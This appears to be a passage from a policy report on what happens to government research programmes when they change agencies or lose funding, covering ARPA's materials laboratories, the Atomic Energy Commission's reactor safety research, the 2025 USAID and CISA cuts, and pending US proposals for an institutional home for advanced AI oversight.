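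This arrangement fitted the new rule badly. Almost all the work was basic research. Physics Today's *NSF may pick up ARPA's interdisciplinary laboratories* (1971) reported that officials could usually justify a laboratory's work as a whole but not each researcher's part in it, while Mansfield wanted a justification for every project. ARPA had approved all its projects in the 1970 review, yet within a year it was trying to hand the laboratories to NSF. Its spokesman cited a tight budget, Congress's wish for NSF to support more basic research, and ARPA's habit of "planting a seed, watering it, getting it growing and then getting out".

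The laboratories had cost ARPA about $17 million a year on average. Under the plan, NSF would pay about $12.8 million a year and ARPA would keep paying about $4 million, partly for buildings. In 1969 the laboratories supported 580 faculty members and 2,400 graduate students, and produced about 350 PhDs a year. NSF was spending $11.6 million a year on materials science, so the transfer would roughly double its programme. NSF took over the laboratories in 1972 and renamed them the Materials Research Laboratories.

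Money was the most important condition. NSF could not have absorbed the laboratories within its existing budget, but the White House budget and science offices helped negotiate the transfer, and the government had already raised NSF's budget request for fiscal 1971 so that the agency could take over good projects the military was dropping. In 2026, after losing so much ground in the executive branch, NSF would find a large enough budget the hardest thing to offer a displaced programme.

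The laboratories also suited NSF because its main purpose was basic science, so research that was hard to defend at the Pentagon needed no special defence there. NSF still insisted on making its own judgment of the work and sent reviewers to the laboratories. Edward Todd, an NSF official, told Physics Today that the agency would drop a laboratory "if we didn't like the science."

Like other grant holders, the researchers worked for universities. ARPA provided only 35% of the laboratories' support in 1969, while the rest of the Defense Department gave 17%, other federal agencies 26%, and industry and universities 22%. The program was also more than ten years old when it moved, and officials had been discussing a transfer for five or six years. *From materials science to nanotechnology*, a history of research centres at Cornell, adds that ARPA made the laboratories more stable as institutions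 by creating a group of peers with sustained funding.

A transfer from the same period went much worse. Budget cuts forced NASA to give up its Electronics Research Center in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which the Department of Transportation took over in July 1970. Physics Today reported that of about 250 physicists working there on NASA problems, only about 90 were expected to stay. The department kept the building and many of the staff but wanted research on transport, so the NASA work did not continue there.

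The materials laboratories kept working on materials but lost part of their original purpose. *Data on US Materials Research Laboratories* notes that NSF dropped "interdisciplinary" from their name, which de-emphasized the goal of bringing disciplines together. Universities had already been resisting that goal, since many faculty members gained less prestige from joint work than from work in their own departments. In 1985 the laboratories were still receiving about $28 million a year from NSF, according to Physics Today (1985). Adjusted for inflation, that was nearly a fifth less than the $12.8 million NSF had planned to take over. In the 1990s NSF replaced the program with new materials research centres that had closer links to industry.

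## Reactor safety research inside the Atomic Energy Commission

ARPA gave up its materials laboratories because their research no longer fit the agency's purpose. At the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the problem was that findings on nuclear reactor safety could slow the agency's main work. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the AEC both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate it. The AEC's regulatory staff decided whether a company could build and run a reactor. Its Division of Reactor Development and Technology designed new kinds of reactor and also controlled the safety research that the regulators needed.

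Milton Shaw directed that division from late 1964. He had been an aide to Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the development of the US nuclear navy, and he shared Rickover's strict standards and abrasive manner. Idaho National Laboratory's *The Shaw Effect* (2024) explains that the regulators had no research budget, so they had to ask Shaw's division for experiments. According to the official history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's licensing work, the regulators could not always find out what a project would cost or when it would finish.

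### Would the water reach the core?

In most American power reactors, water under high pressure carries heat away from a core of thousands of uranium fuel rods. According to Krause (1977), if a large pipe broke, the pressure would plummet, the water would flash to steam, and within ten seconds an emergency system would start sending in more water. The chain reaction would already have stopped, because it needs liquid water, but radioactive material in the fuel would still produce enough heat to melt the core if the emergency water did not reach it.

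Nobody had tested an emergency cooling system in a working reactor during a loss-of-coolant accident. This mattered more as manufacturers moved from a 515-megawatt plant in 1963 to 1,000-megawatt designs in 1965. Until then the AEC had relied on the containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, as the last defence. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that a melted core could break through it. The safety of a large plant therefore depended on keeping the core from melting.

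The AEC's main experiment on the question was the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), a 50-megawatt reactor at its testing station in Idaho. Phillips Petroleum, which ran much of the station under contract, started the $19.4 million programme in 1963. The plan was to break a coolant pipe, hold back the emergency water and study the fuel as it melted. In 1967 the AEC changed the programme's purpose to testing whether emergency cooling worked.

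### Ten years of delay

| Plan | Expected date of the nuclear tests |
|---|---|
| Original design | Winter of 1968 |
| 1967 plan | From May 1971 |
| Estimate in early 1970 | Late 1974 |
| Actual first test | December 1978 |

Shaw blamed Phillips for the delays. He complained in 1968 that the company had not hired enough good engineers, and an AEC report called its performance "far short of being adequate". The change of purpose also forced Phillips to redesign the reactor, which nearly stopped construction for two years.

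Shaw himself added to the delay by applying strict quality standards to every part of LOFT. He argued that a faulty component could spoil the results. Phillips replied that engineers were building the reactor to put it through an accident, so it did not need to meet the standards of a commercial plant. The specifications for one pump were so demanding that some suppliers refused to bid. Idaho's scientists saw these rules as the main obstacle and resented Shaw's criticism of Phillips.

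Both sides had a point, and the delay did not result simply from the AEC neglecting safety, but the commissioners did not treat the experiment as urgent. They licensed plants throughout these years while the test that would show whether the plants' emergency cooling worked was repeatedly delayed.

### From water reactors to the breeder

The AEC most wanted to develop the breeder reactor, which turns common uranium into plutonium and so makes more fuel than it uses. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, called it "a priority national goal". The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, was impatient for results.

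The war in Vietnam and new social programmes were straining the federal budget. The Bureau of the Budget, OMB's predecessor, asked the AEC why it needed more money for safety research when it was already licensing reactors it considered safe. The AEC answered that many questions remained open, but the bureau refused most of the requested increase. Shaw then had to divide a tight budget between existing reactors and the breeder.

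Shaw cut safety research on existing reactors. The AEC spent more than $30 million a year on it in the mid-1960s, but only about $23 million a year between 1968 and 1971. Breeder safety research received $5.2 million in fiscal 1969 and $7 million in fiscal 1970. These sums are close to the size of the cut, which suggests that Shaw mostly moved money from existing reactor safety to breeder safety.

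*ECCS Integrity Questioned*, an account of the cooling dispute, reports more serious allegations, published in the journal Science, that Shaw's division secretly used safety money to speed up the breeder. Cochran, in *Introduction*, also cites an estimate that the AEC had diverted many of its general technology and safety programmes to the breeder's problems. Neither account establishes how much money was involved, but the published totals show the AEC's priorities. The breeder programme cost $682 million from 1969 through 1972, or about $170 million a year, more than seven times what the AEC was spending on the safety of existing reactors at about the same time.

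The Physics Today opinion article *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design* blames Shaw for narrowing the country's nuclear programme to the breeder. The official history puts more of the responsibility on the commissioners, who supported how he divided the money. According to the history, even loud protests from the regulatory staff would probably not have changed that division. This explanation is more convincing, because a different director would have had to satisfy the same superiors and the same congressional committee. The breeder never justified the effort, and Congress cancelled the demonstration plant at Clinch River, Tennessee, in the 1980s.

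The cuts hurt smaller projects more than LOFT, whose funding rose slowly. The AEC had to suspend or end several tests, and its Idaho contractor laid off researchers.

### The tests of 1970 and 1971

While LOFT was delayed, Idaho's researchers used Semiscale, a small model of a reactor's cooling system with an electric heater in place of nuclear fuel. In November and December 1970 they ran four tests in which they heated the model, let its water escape through a break, and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure held the emergency water back, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

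The model's core was nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a real plant, and it had a single cooling loop where commercial reactors had two to four, so the water had fewer ways to get in. Because of these differences, the result did not prove that emergency cooling would fail in a power station. But nobody had predicted it, which cast doubt on the calculations manufacturers and regulators were using to judge real plants.

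Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee found a second problem, in the metal tubes that hold the fuel. Manufacturers' experiments had indicated the tubes would swell by no more than 60% in an accident, but in Oak Ridge's tests the swelling could exceed 100%, enough to obstruct the flow of water. Manufacturers also said the tubes would stay sound up to 2,700°F, but at Oak Ridge they became brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or after 35 minutes at 1,950°F.

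Harold Price, the AEC's director of regulation, set up a task force under Stephen Hanauer, a former professor of nuclear engineering. Hanauer soon learned that the contractor had dismantled the Semiscale model to build a better one, and that there was no money to reassemble it. Eight of the twelve researchers supporting LOFT were due to lose their jobs within months. Hanauer asked one of Shaw's deputies, "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?"

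The AEC tried to keep the results secret while the task force worked, and told the Joint Committee only after two of its members heard about them on a visit to Idaho. The Washington Post published the story on 26 May 1971. The AEC had feared that opponents of nuclear power would use the tests to delay new plants, and the concealment gave them a second complaint. In June, before the task force had finished, the AEC issued interim rules that limited the temperature of the fuel tubes to 2,300°F in an accident and required manufacturers to assume that much of the emergency water would be lost. A few plants had to reduce their power, by up to an estimated 7 or 8%.

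Seaborg also asked the White House budget office to restore money it had cut from safety research. He got an extra $2 million. His assistant general manager for reactors, George Kavanagh, thought the AEC needed $30 million to $40 million.

### The hearings and the dissenters

The dispute continued after the interim rules. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology, said emergency cooling systems were likely to fail. In December 1971 a licensing board said it lacked enough information to approve the Indian Point II plant in New York. The AEC then held 135 days of public hearings on the rules between January 1972 and July 1973, which produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript.

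Scientists in the AEC's own laboratories shared some of the critics' doubts. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, had already told the AEC that his staff were not sure the 2,300°F limit would keep the tubes from becoming brittle. Oak Ridge researchers presented their results at the hearings with some success, and in December 1973 the AEC issued final rules that lowered the limit to 2,200°F.

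Scientists who disagreed with AEC policy had good reason to worry about their careers. According to allegations in *Science*, Shaw's division forbade safety researchers to contact the regulatory staff directly. In 1972, *Science* reporter Robert Gillette described how Idaho scientists met him at night on a back street and drove him to one of their homes to talk. The title of one of his articles that year described the way of the dissenter at the AEC as hard.

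Many people in Idaho believed that Shaw and Aerojet, the company that had replaced Phillips, were getting rid of employees who disagreed with them. It is harder to show that managers dismissed anyone for testifying, because budget cuts account for many of the layoffs. Aerojet was also hiring for LOFT while it let local staff go, which could look like retaliation whether or not it was. A regulator loses useful information when researchers are afraid to talk, even if nobody is punished. In September 1974 a technical leader at the Idaho laboratory resigned in protest, and The New York Times put his letter on its front page.

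### Weinberg's dismissal

Alvin Weinberg had directed Oak Ridge since the 1950s and was one of the country's best-known reactor scientists. The National Academy of Engineering's *Alvin M. Weinberg* (2008) says his views on nuclear energy, especially his growing concern about reactor safety, put him at odds with the AEC. In 1972 Union Carbide, which ran the laboratory for the AEC, told him he was fired. He took a year's leave and formally resigned in December 1973. Weinberg later recalled that Chet Holifield, a senior member of the Joint Committee, told him anyone so worried about reactor safety should perhaps leave nuclear energy.

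The disagreement extended to the choice of breeder reactor. Weinberg championed a rival design that used molten salt, which he thought safer than most other designs. Oak Ridge had run a small molten-salt reactor successfully until 1969. ORNL Review's *Responding to Social Needs* (1992) reports that in January 1973 Shaw's division ordered the laboratory to stop the remaining work within three weeks. By then budget shortfalls had cut the laboratory's staff from nearly 5,500 to fewer than 3,800 in five years.

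In an interview quoted in Nuclear Green's *Milton Shaw* (2008), Weinberg said he admired Shaw in many ways, and that Shaw had "a single-minded commitment to do what he was told to do". Weinberg thought the AEC had decided that his views were out of touch with the industry's direction. His account fits an agency removing a director who opposed its main project on safety and design grounds better than it fits a personal feud.

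### The 1974 split and the research office

The AEC tried to repair its safety research before Congress acted. Dixy Lee Ray, who became chairman in 1973, took the work on existing reactors away from Shaw, gave it to a new division and pushed for much more money. These changes made it easier to argue that the AEC could reform itself, although she acted only after two years of bad publicity and a long public hearing.

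Congress passed the Energy Reorganization Act in October 1974. It abolished the AEC and gave its research and development to a new Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Department of Energy three years later. Licensing went to the NRC, an independent five-member commission that some current proposals for overseeing AI cite as a model. According to the NRC's *Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research* (2010), the new regulator opened on 19 January 1975.

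The NRC's summary of its first fifty years attributes the split to criticism of the AEC's conflict of interest. The cooling dispute had made that conflict widely known, but the split had other causes. In June 1973 President Nixon, who wanted a single agency for all kinds of energy, had asked Ray to review the country's energy research. That autumn's oil crisis strengthened the case for such an agency. Congress might not have broken up the AEC so soon if safety critics alone had wanted it to.

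The act also required the NRC to have an Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research, so regulators would no longer have to ask a development division for experiments. Under OpenJurist's text of *42 USC 5845*, the office's director may report directly to the commissioners, who appoint the director and can remove that person at any time. The office does the research the NRC needs for licensing and related regulation. Congress widened this slightly in 1977 by telling the NRC to plan research on improved safety systems, according to the notes to *42 U.S.C. § 5845*. The law makes the office permanent but sets no minimum budget.

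### The case for keeping research with the promoter

There was a reasonable case for the old arrangement. The AEC owned the laboratories and a remote site where engineers could safely stage a reactor accident. Its budget could cover projects like LOFT. Manufacturers would not pay for more of this research because they considered their designs already safe, and a small regulator starting from nothing could not have built such facilities.

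Kavanagh, Shaw's superior, had defended the arrangement to the Joint Committee in 1967. He said regulators would always have more questions and researchers would always take longer than regulators wished, but the programme worked because both were committed to safety. The AEC's record partly supports him. Its own laboratories discovered the problems with emergency cooling, and its regulators changed the rules about seven months after the first Semiscale test.

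These arguments are mostly about who has the skill and equipment to do the research. The trouble at the AEC was over who chose which research to pay for, and Congress found a way to separate the two. A clause in *Section 5845* (Civic Source) requires other federal agencies to provide the NRC with research services and lets them charge for the work, so the NRC could use the old AEC laboratories without owning them. *History of the Engineering Technology Division* (Greenstreet, 1992) records that the NRC took over as sponsor of Oak Ridge's safety programme, which kept many of the same scientists.

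### The office after 1975

The new arrangement produced the evidence the regulators had been waiting for. By the end of 1982, engineers had run 43 LOFT tests, some with nuclear fuel and some without. The results showed that the licensing rules were cautious, so a real reactor would probably have coped better than the rules assumed. The AEC's engineers had been right that emergency cooling could be made to work, but they could not prove it for most of the 1970s.

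Oak Ridge's experiments for the NRC also ran until 1982. In one set, researchers heated about 110 single fuel tubes until they burst, then repeated the tests on bundles of up to 64 tubes. They concluded that swollen tubes were very unlikely to block the flow of water completely, which addressed much of the concern that Oak Ridge's results had raised in 1971.

Independence did not ensure that the NRC focused its research on the greatest risks. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators, misled by their instruments, made the emergency worse. Safety research had concentrated on broken pipes, according to the ORNL Review. A risk study commissioned by the AEC and published by the NRC in 1975 had already rated small leaks and human error as greater dangers than a large pipe break. The NRC still spent heavily on studying large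 breaks, which were the basis of its licensing rules and had been the subject of the public dispute. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found "a number of inadequacies" in the NRC and recommended restructuring it.

The NRC's research spending then fell from about $200 million a year in the early 1980s to well under half of that by the late 1990s, even before adjusting for inflation. Some decline was reasonable, because the largest experiments had ended and American companies had stopped ordering new reactors. But in 1990 Congress required the NRC to recover nearly all its budget from fees on the companies it regulates. That gave the industry a direct financial reason to oppose research it considered unnecessary, as manufacturers had done in the 1960s.

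The law kept the research office open through these cuts but did not protect its budget, even though no breeder programme was competing for the money.

Although the NRC was separate from the agency that promoted nuclear power, a president who wanted more reactors could still influence it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reorganise and speed up its licensing, and in June he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson before the end of a fixed term. The commissioners choose the head of the research office, so a president who can replace them can also influence that choice without changing the 1974 act.

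## Programmes caught in the 2025 cuts to USAID and CISA

In 2025 the Trump administration closed the US Agency for International Development (USAID) and shrank the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which it accused of censorship. Both agencies ran technical programmes unrelated to the administration's complaints. What happened to those programmes gives some idea of whether it is worse for a programme to lose its parent agency or to belong to one the president distrusts.

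### The end of USAID

President Kennedy created USAID by executive order in 1961, and Congress recognised it in law as an agency in 1998. It ran much of the country's development and humanitarian aid. On the day he returned to office, Trump froze development aid for 90 days, arguing that the aid bureaucracy did not serve American interests. Officials ordered contractors to stop work and then cancelled most of the agency's programmes. The State Department took over the remaining programmes on 1 July 2025. Congress had not voted to abolish USAID, but the agency's legal status did not stop the administration from cancelling its contracts and dismissing most of its staff.

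### The famine forecasts

USAID set up the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) in 1985, after famines in East and West Africa. According to Kent's *A US-run system alerts the world to famines*, it forecast food shortages in more than 30 countries. Analysts combine satellite images and climate data from NASA and other federal agencies with crop reports and market prices. They can often predict a major crisis up to nine months ahead, which gives aid groups time to ship supplies. In 2024, USAID used the forecasts to choose where to drop food in Sudan's Nuba Mountains, according to NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026).

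The stop-work orders of January 2025 halted FEWS NET. Michigan Public (2025) reported in February that the network's website showed only a notice that the site and its data were "currently unavailable". The United Nations and the World Food Programme still published their own hunger data, but aid workers considered FEWS NET's forecasts the best available. The gap also affected people outside the aid agencies. Eco-Business' *Global hunger monitor faces 'large gap' after US aid cuts* describes Luis Treminio, who had passed the network's bulletins on to farmers in El Salvador for years.

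The administration revived FEWS NET within about six months, using the same contractors. Devex's *FEWS NET, once USAID's flagship famine warning system, is back online* reported that Chemonics, the main contractor, had restarted some work several weeks earlier and that the American Institutes for Research had also resumed work. The State Department became the network's new parent agency on 1 July, according to USGS's *Early Warning System for Food Security*. The network was still returning gradually in August.

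A year later the new parent's policies affected what the network published. In August 2026 Jeremy Konyndyk, the president of Refugees International and a former senior USAID official, noticed that Somalia was blank on the network's map, although about 6.5 million Somalis, a third of the population, faced acute food insecurity. The network had also left Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen out of a regular brief on food aid needs. The administration had cut aid to all three, and Konyndyk told NPR that officials did not want their own system to document the damage.

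The State Department replied that coverage had always varied with need, access, cost and policy priorities. That is possible, since the government has less use for a planning tool in countries where it sends little aid. But Somalia's need had grown, and the department promised to resume reporting on all three countries only 17 days after the brief came out. Several organisations, including the Rockefeller Foundation, had protested by then. The 2025 shutdown was a side effect of a freeze on nearly every kind of foreign aid. The 2026 omissions look more like an attempt to avoid the network's findings. The network had also published nothing on hunger in Gaza since the previous autumn.

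### The health surveys

USAID had funded the Demographic and Health Surveys since 1984. Interviewers visited a representative sample of households in a country, usually about every five years, and asked about births, deaths, vaccination, contraception, HIV and access to clean water. Because the questions were standard, researchers could compare countries and follow changes over time. In many poor countries, official records of births and deaths are too incomplete for this. Abdel Ghany's *Written evidence* (2026) to a British parliamentary committee reports that for 86 countries the surveys were the only source for annual estimates of child or adult mortality.

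The UN's population estimates also depend on the Demographic and Health Surveys. PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026) cites an analysis by the UN's population division of the data behind its 2024 estimates. The surveys supplied 16% of the data on deaths of children under five worldwide, and 57% for the least developed countries.

The government cancelled its contract with ICF, the company that ran the Demographic and Health Surveys. The contract was worth $236.8 million and was due to run from 2024 to 2029, according to Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*. Abdel Ghany dates the cancellation to January 2025, when the aid freeze began. PRB's *Collaborating for Action on the Future of Demographic and Health Surveys* (2025) gives 24 February, which is probably the date of the formal termination. The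 cancellation affected about 60 planned surveys, 25 of which were already in progress.

For several months researchers could not request data for new projects, and no new data appeared. Some feared the archive would disappear and shared copies with one another without permission. Abdel Ghany points out that the sharing may have infringed the rights of the people surveyed and of the national statistical agencies that owned the data.

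That July, the Gates Foundation granted $39 million over 35 months, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. ICF reopened the archive with a much smaller staff. By May 2026 it had released six new datasets in six months and had 15 surveys under way. The two grants come to about $15 million a year, less than a third of the roughly $47 million a year that the cancelled contract would have averaged. Total spending fell by less, because governments and other donors pay for some surveys directly. Countries that had never relied on USAID's money continued their surveys without interruption.

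The grants do not pay for training statisticians in poor countries or for research on survey methods. The Gates money ends in June 2028, and a UN task force expects to propose a long-term arrangement in March 2027. In the meantime, ICF keeps the archive, and no public body is clearly in charge of it. In May 2026 the company invited partners to host backup copies, but Abdel Ghany questions whether ICF has the legal right to do so.

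The cancellation was also a side effect of wider cuts. Devex describes it as part of a much larger termination of aid contracts, and officials gave no reason specific to the surveys. But the State Department took over the famine network and left the surveys to private donors. The department could use forecasts of where food would run out, whereas the surveys mostly served other governments, the UN and academics.

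### CISA and the accusation of censorship

Congress created CISA in 2018, in an act Trump signed, to protect federal computer networks and help the owners of power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure. It also helped state and local officials defend elections against hackers. During the 2020 election it ran a website, "Rumor Control", that rebutted false claims about voting. It also sent social media companies election officials' reports of false posts, and the companies decided whether to remove them. Trump fired CISA's director, Chris Krebs, after Krebs publicly said the vote had been secure.

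Many conservatives saw this work as a way for the government to suppress lawful opinions. Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, said in 2025 that CISA had acted as "the ministry of truth", according to eSecurity Planet's *Trump's 2026 Budget Guts CISA* (2025). In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit over contacts between social media companies and several federal bodies, including CISA, because the plaintiffs had not shown that the government caused the harm they complained of. The Court did not decide whether the contacts amounted to censorship.

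The work was a very small part of CISA. The election security programme had 14 positions and $36.7 million, and much of that went on ordinary cybersecurity, such as warning local officials about ransomware and phishing. According to the Brennan Center, more than a dozen staff tracked foreign disinformation in elections.

### What CISA lost

In February 2025 CISA placed on leave ten regional election security advisers and its staff working on foreign misinformation (NPR, 2025). NIST was preparing to dismiss its newest employees that month. Votebeat's *Trump's cuts to federal cybersecurity agency CISA leave election officials worried* (2025) put CISA's dismissals at about 130. In March the government stopped funding the Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center (EI-ISAC), which sent warnings about cyber threats to local election offices.

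By April officials were planning to remove some 1,300 people from CISA, including about half of the full-time staff. Temple-Raston and Smalley (2025), in *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA*, connected the plan to the White House's anger over the alleged suppression of conservative views. Nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of the workforce, were eventually fired or left, according to Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*. The counts of election and misinformation staff add up to only about 40 people, or 4% of the losses, even if nobody was counted twice.

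Some of the others had worked on the agency's core tasks. The Next Web's *Trump's FY27 budget would cut $700M from CISA and kill election security* (2026) reports that CISA lost its red team. The administration also fired people who responded to cyberattacks and monitored networks. A court ordered the administration to reinstate some of them, and it then put them on paid leave.

Trump's budget request for fiscal 2026 asked Congress to cut CISA's budget by $495 million and its positions from 3,732 to 2,649. The table shows some of the proposed cuts, with figures from eSecurity Planet, Cybersecurity Dive and Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1,000 positions* (2025). A dash means the reports give no figure.

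| Work | Positions cut | Money cut | Link to the censorship dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election security | 14 | $36.7m | Direct |
| Relations with industry, advisory councils and foreign partners | 120 | $54.7m | Claimed by the White House in 2026 |
| Inspecting chemical plants | 223 | – | None; the law authorising it had lapsed |
| Bombing prevention and school safety | 63 | – | None; officials called these state responsibilities |
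| Cybersecurity training | – | $45.0m | None |
| Joint Collaborative Environment, a system for sharing threat data | – | $36.5m | None |
| Vulnerability assessments | – | $30.8m | None |
| Services to other federal agencies | – | $19.7m | None |
| Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with companies | – | $14.0m | None |

The last five rows total $146 million, four times the cut to election security. The staff figures are harder to interpret because they count positions, many of them vacant after the departures. MeriTalk's *White House Eyes 29% CISA Workforce Cut* said it was unclear whether the request accounted for staff who had already left.

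For fiscal 2027 Trump asked Congress to cut another $707 million from CISA's programmes. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget* (2026), the net reduction would be about $360 million, because CISA would take over work on chemical, biological and nuclear threats from another Homeland Security office. CISA would also lose about 867 positions and its whole election security programme.

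### The reasons and the objections

The administration said it was returning CISA to its core mission of defending federal networks and critical infrastructure. The White House's *Department of Homeland Security*, a chapter of the 2027 budget, accuses CISA of being "more focused on censorship than on protecting the Nation's critical systems" and says some of its offices duplicated state and federal programmes.

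The complaint about duplication may be fair for some programmes, such as school safety, but the complaint about censorship cannot explain a $707 million cut. Congress had given the whole election security programme $39.6 million for 2026, about 6% of that sum. The White House extended the censorship accusation to the offices that dealt with industry and foreign governments, which it called a "key hub in the Censorship Industrial Complex". That accusation is less convincing because, a year earlier, CISA had justified cutting the same kinds of office by saying that this would improve its "operational effectiveness".

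State officials from Michigan and Georgia told a House hearing in April 2026 that the cuts had damaged their relations with CISA before the November midterms, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Federal drawdown of election support 'destroyed' ongoing relationships, experts say* (2026). Democrats organised the hearing, but Republicans were also worried. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, said Congress had to make sure the agency had the resources it needed. Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026) reported concern in both parties about CISA's loss of a third of its staff.

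### What Congress could and could not restore

Congress gave CISA $2.6 billion for fiscal 2026, compared with about $3 billion when Trump took office. Nextgov/FCW reported that lawmakers had significantly narrowed the cuts he wanted, but CyberScoop's *Congressional appropriators move to extend information-sharing law, fund CISA* reported that they went along with much of his request, an account that fits these totals better. Lawmakers defended particular activities more firmly. The negotiators' explanatory statement, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee, set aside $20 million to fill critical positions in areas such as threat hunting. It also directed CISA to keep enough staff to carry out its legal duties and allocated $39.6 million to election security, including the EI-ISAC.

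The bill became law on 30 April 2026, after a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security that had begun in February. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, had already announced plans to hire about 300 people. By September about 250 recruits were awaiting clearance, and CISA was giving priority to operational teams and regional staff (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). But in a letter published by the Office of Senator Padilla (2026), two senior Democrats complained that CISA had given none of the money to the EI-ISAC. The EI-ISAC still served election offices that paid for membership, but it no longer reached many that could not afford the fees.

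The administration's choices once it had money to rebuild are the best evidence of which cuts it had intended. It tried to replace technical staff whose work nobody had criticised, so their loss was an unintended result, partly of the quarrel over censorship and partly of government-wide staff cuts. But it withheld the EI-ISAC's funds even after Congress had directed it to spend them, which fits Homeland Security's earlier statement that the centre no longer aligned with its mission. The cuts to election work were therefore deliberate, although they also removed protection against hackers that had little to do with anyone's speech. CISA still had some contact with state voting officials, and held a security call with them in August (Landers, 2026, *State voting officials join CISA security call with election 85 days away*).

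Congress had let the legal authority for chemical plant inspections expire in 2023, so the plan to end them was neither a side effect of the wider cuts nor a punishment.

### Why some programmes recovered better

| Programme | Home or funder in 2026 | What helped it | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEWS NET | State Department | Contractors able to restart, and aid planners who needed the forecasts | Freedom to choose which countries it covers |
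| Demographic and Health Surveys | Gates Foundation and Bloomberg Philanthropies | A company that kept the archive, and users around the world | Government money, a public overseer and funds after June 2028 |
| EI-ISAC | Its paying members | A separate organisation, and support in Congress | Federal money and many small election offices |
| CISA's misinformation team | None | None | Staff and funds |
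| CISA's technical teams | CISA | Support in both parties, and duties set by law | Many experienced staff |

The two USAID programmes were easy to stop because the government could end their contracts with a letter. They were also easier to restart than CISA's work, because the people who knew how to run them worked for outside companies. ICF still had the survey archive when the Gates Foundation offered money, and Chemonics could bring the famine analysts back within months. CISA's specialists were mostly government employees, so replacing them meant recruiting new people and getting them security clearances.

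Outside funders rescued only part of the surveys, but they gave the managers some independence from American politics. A private donor could not easily have replaced CISA's technical teams, whose work depends on access to government networks and classified intelligence. Private support is also less useful to a programme that needs the government's authority. The EI-ISAC, for example, could sell memberships but had no power to make CISA share information.

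FEWS NET suffered less lasting damage than CISA's election programme, even though USAID closed and CISA survived, with a statute and funding from Congress. The administration's view of the work mattered more than whether the parent agency survived. However, the cases also differ in who ran the programmes, which was contractors at USAID and mostly civil servants at CISA.

CISA was still short of staff after the 2025 cuts when Trump's June 2026 order gave it a leading role in AI testing.

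## Proposals for a permanent home

By December 2026, members of Congress had written four bills that would house the US government's oversight of advanced AI in the Commerce Department and one that would put it in the Energy Department. None had become law. The heads of two leading AI companies had made their own proposals, one for a federal regulator and the other for an industry-funded body. Meanwhile, the White House had been moving the work towards itself and the security agencies, which it could do without legislation.

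### The Commerce Department

The smallest change would leave the US centre at NIST and establish it in law. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill, which the House Science Committee approved unanimously on 25 June 2026, would do this. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the centre would become the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill authorises $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice what the centre received for 2026, but the appropriations committees would still decide each year how much to grant. The bill also caps the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew the amendment, acknowledging that the right number was not yet clear.

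A House Science Committee (2026) draft dated 16 June gave the Commerce Department 60 days to establish the centre. The committee's later text gives the Commerce Secretary, acting through the head of NIST, three months to appoint a director with suitable experience. The bill's passage on the post sets no term of office and no limit on dismissal.

Supporters of a home at NIST want a body that measures AI without regulating it. A companion proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct the centre to track how well AI systems can develop their successors. In a statement from Rep. Whitesides's office, one of the act's sponsors said NIST needed a clear view of these abilities while they were still emerging.

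The main objection is that a laboratory without legal powers cannot stop the release of a dangerous model. If Congress gave NIST such powers, companies might become as guarded with it as they are with any regulator. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan introduced in July, deals with this by creating a separate officer, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Under Secretary would write rules, receive reports of accidents and license private "independent verification organizations". The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would have to hire one of these organizations to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its risk of catastrophe.

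A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, so after at most 135 days the Secretary would need a new finding to extend the suspension. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. That would make it harder to repeat the sudden export controls that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026.

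Andrew Freedman, who heads the non-profit Fathom, defended the reliance on private verifiers in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, arguing that rules fixed in law cannot keep up with AI but "a competitive market of independent verifiers" can. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a similar blueprint, doubts that such a market is needed yet. It argues that, with only about five companies at the frontier, government testers could be faster and more independent. It also warns that a legal check before release binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity", because the government must keep pace with every new model.

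The LessWrong essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out another weakness in the bill's design. The Commerce Secretary alone would appoint the new Under Secretary, whereas the president appoints every other Under Secretary of Commerce and the Senate confirms them. An earlier draft gave most of the new officer's responsibilities to the director of the US centre and established the centre in law. The July bill doesn't mention the centre, which would therefore remain an executive creation alongside a new statutory office.

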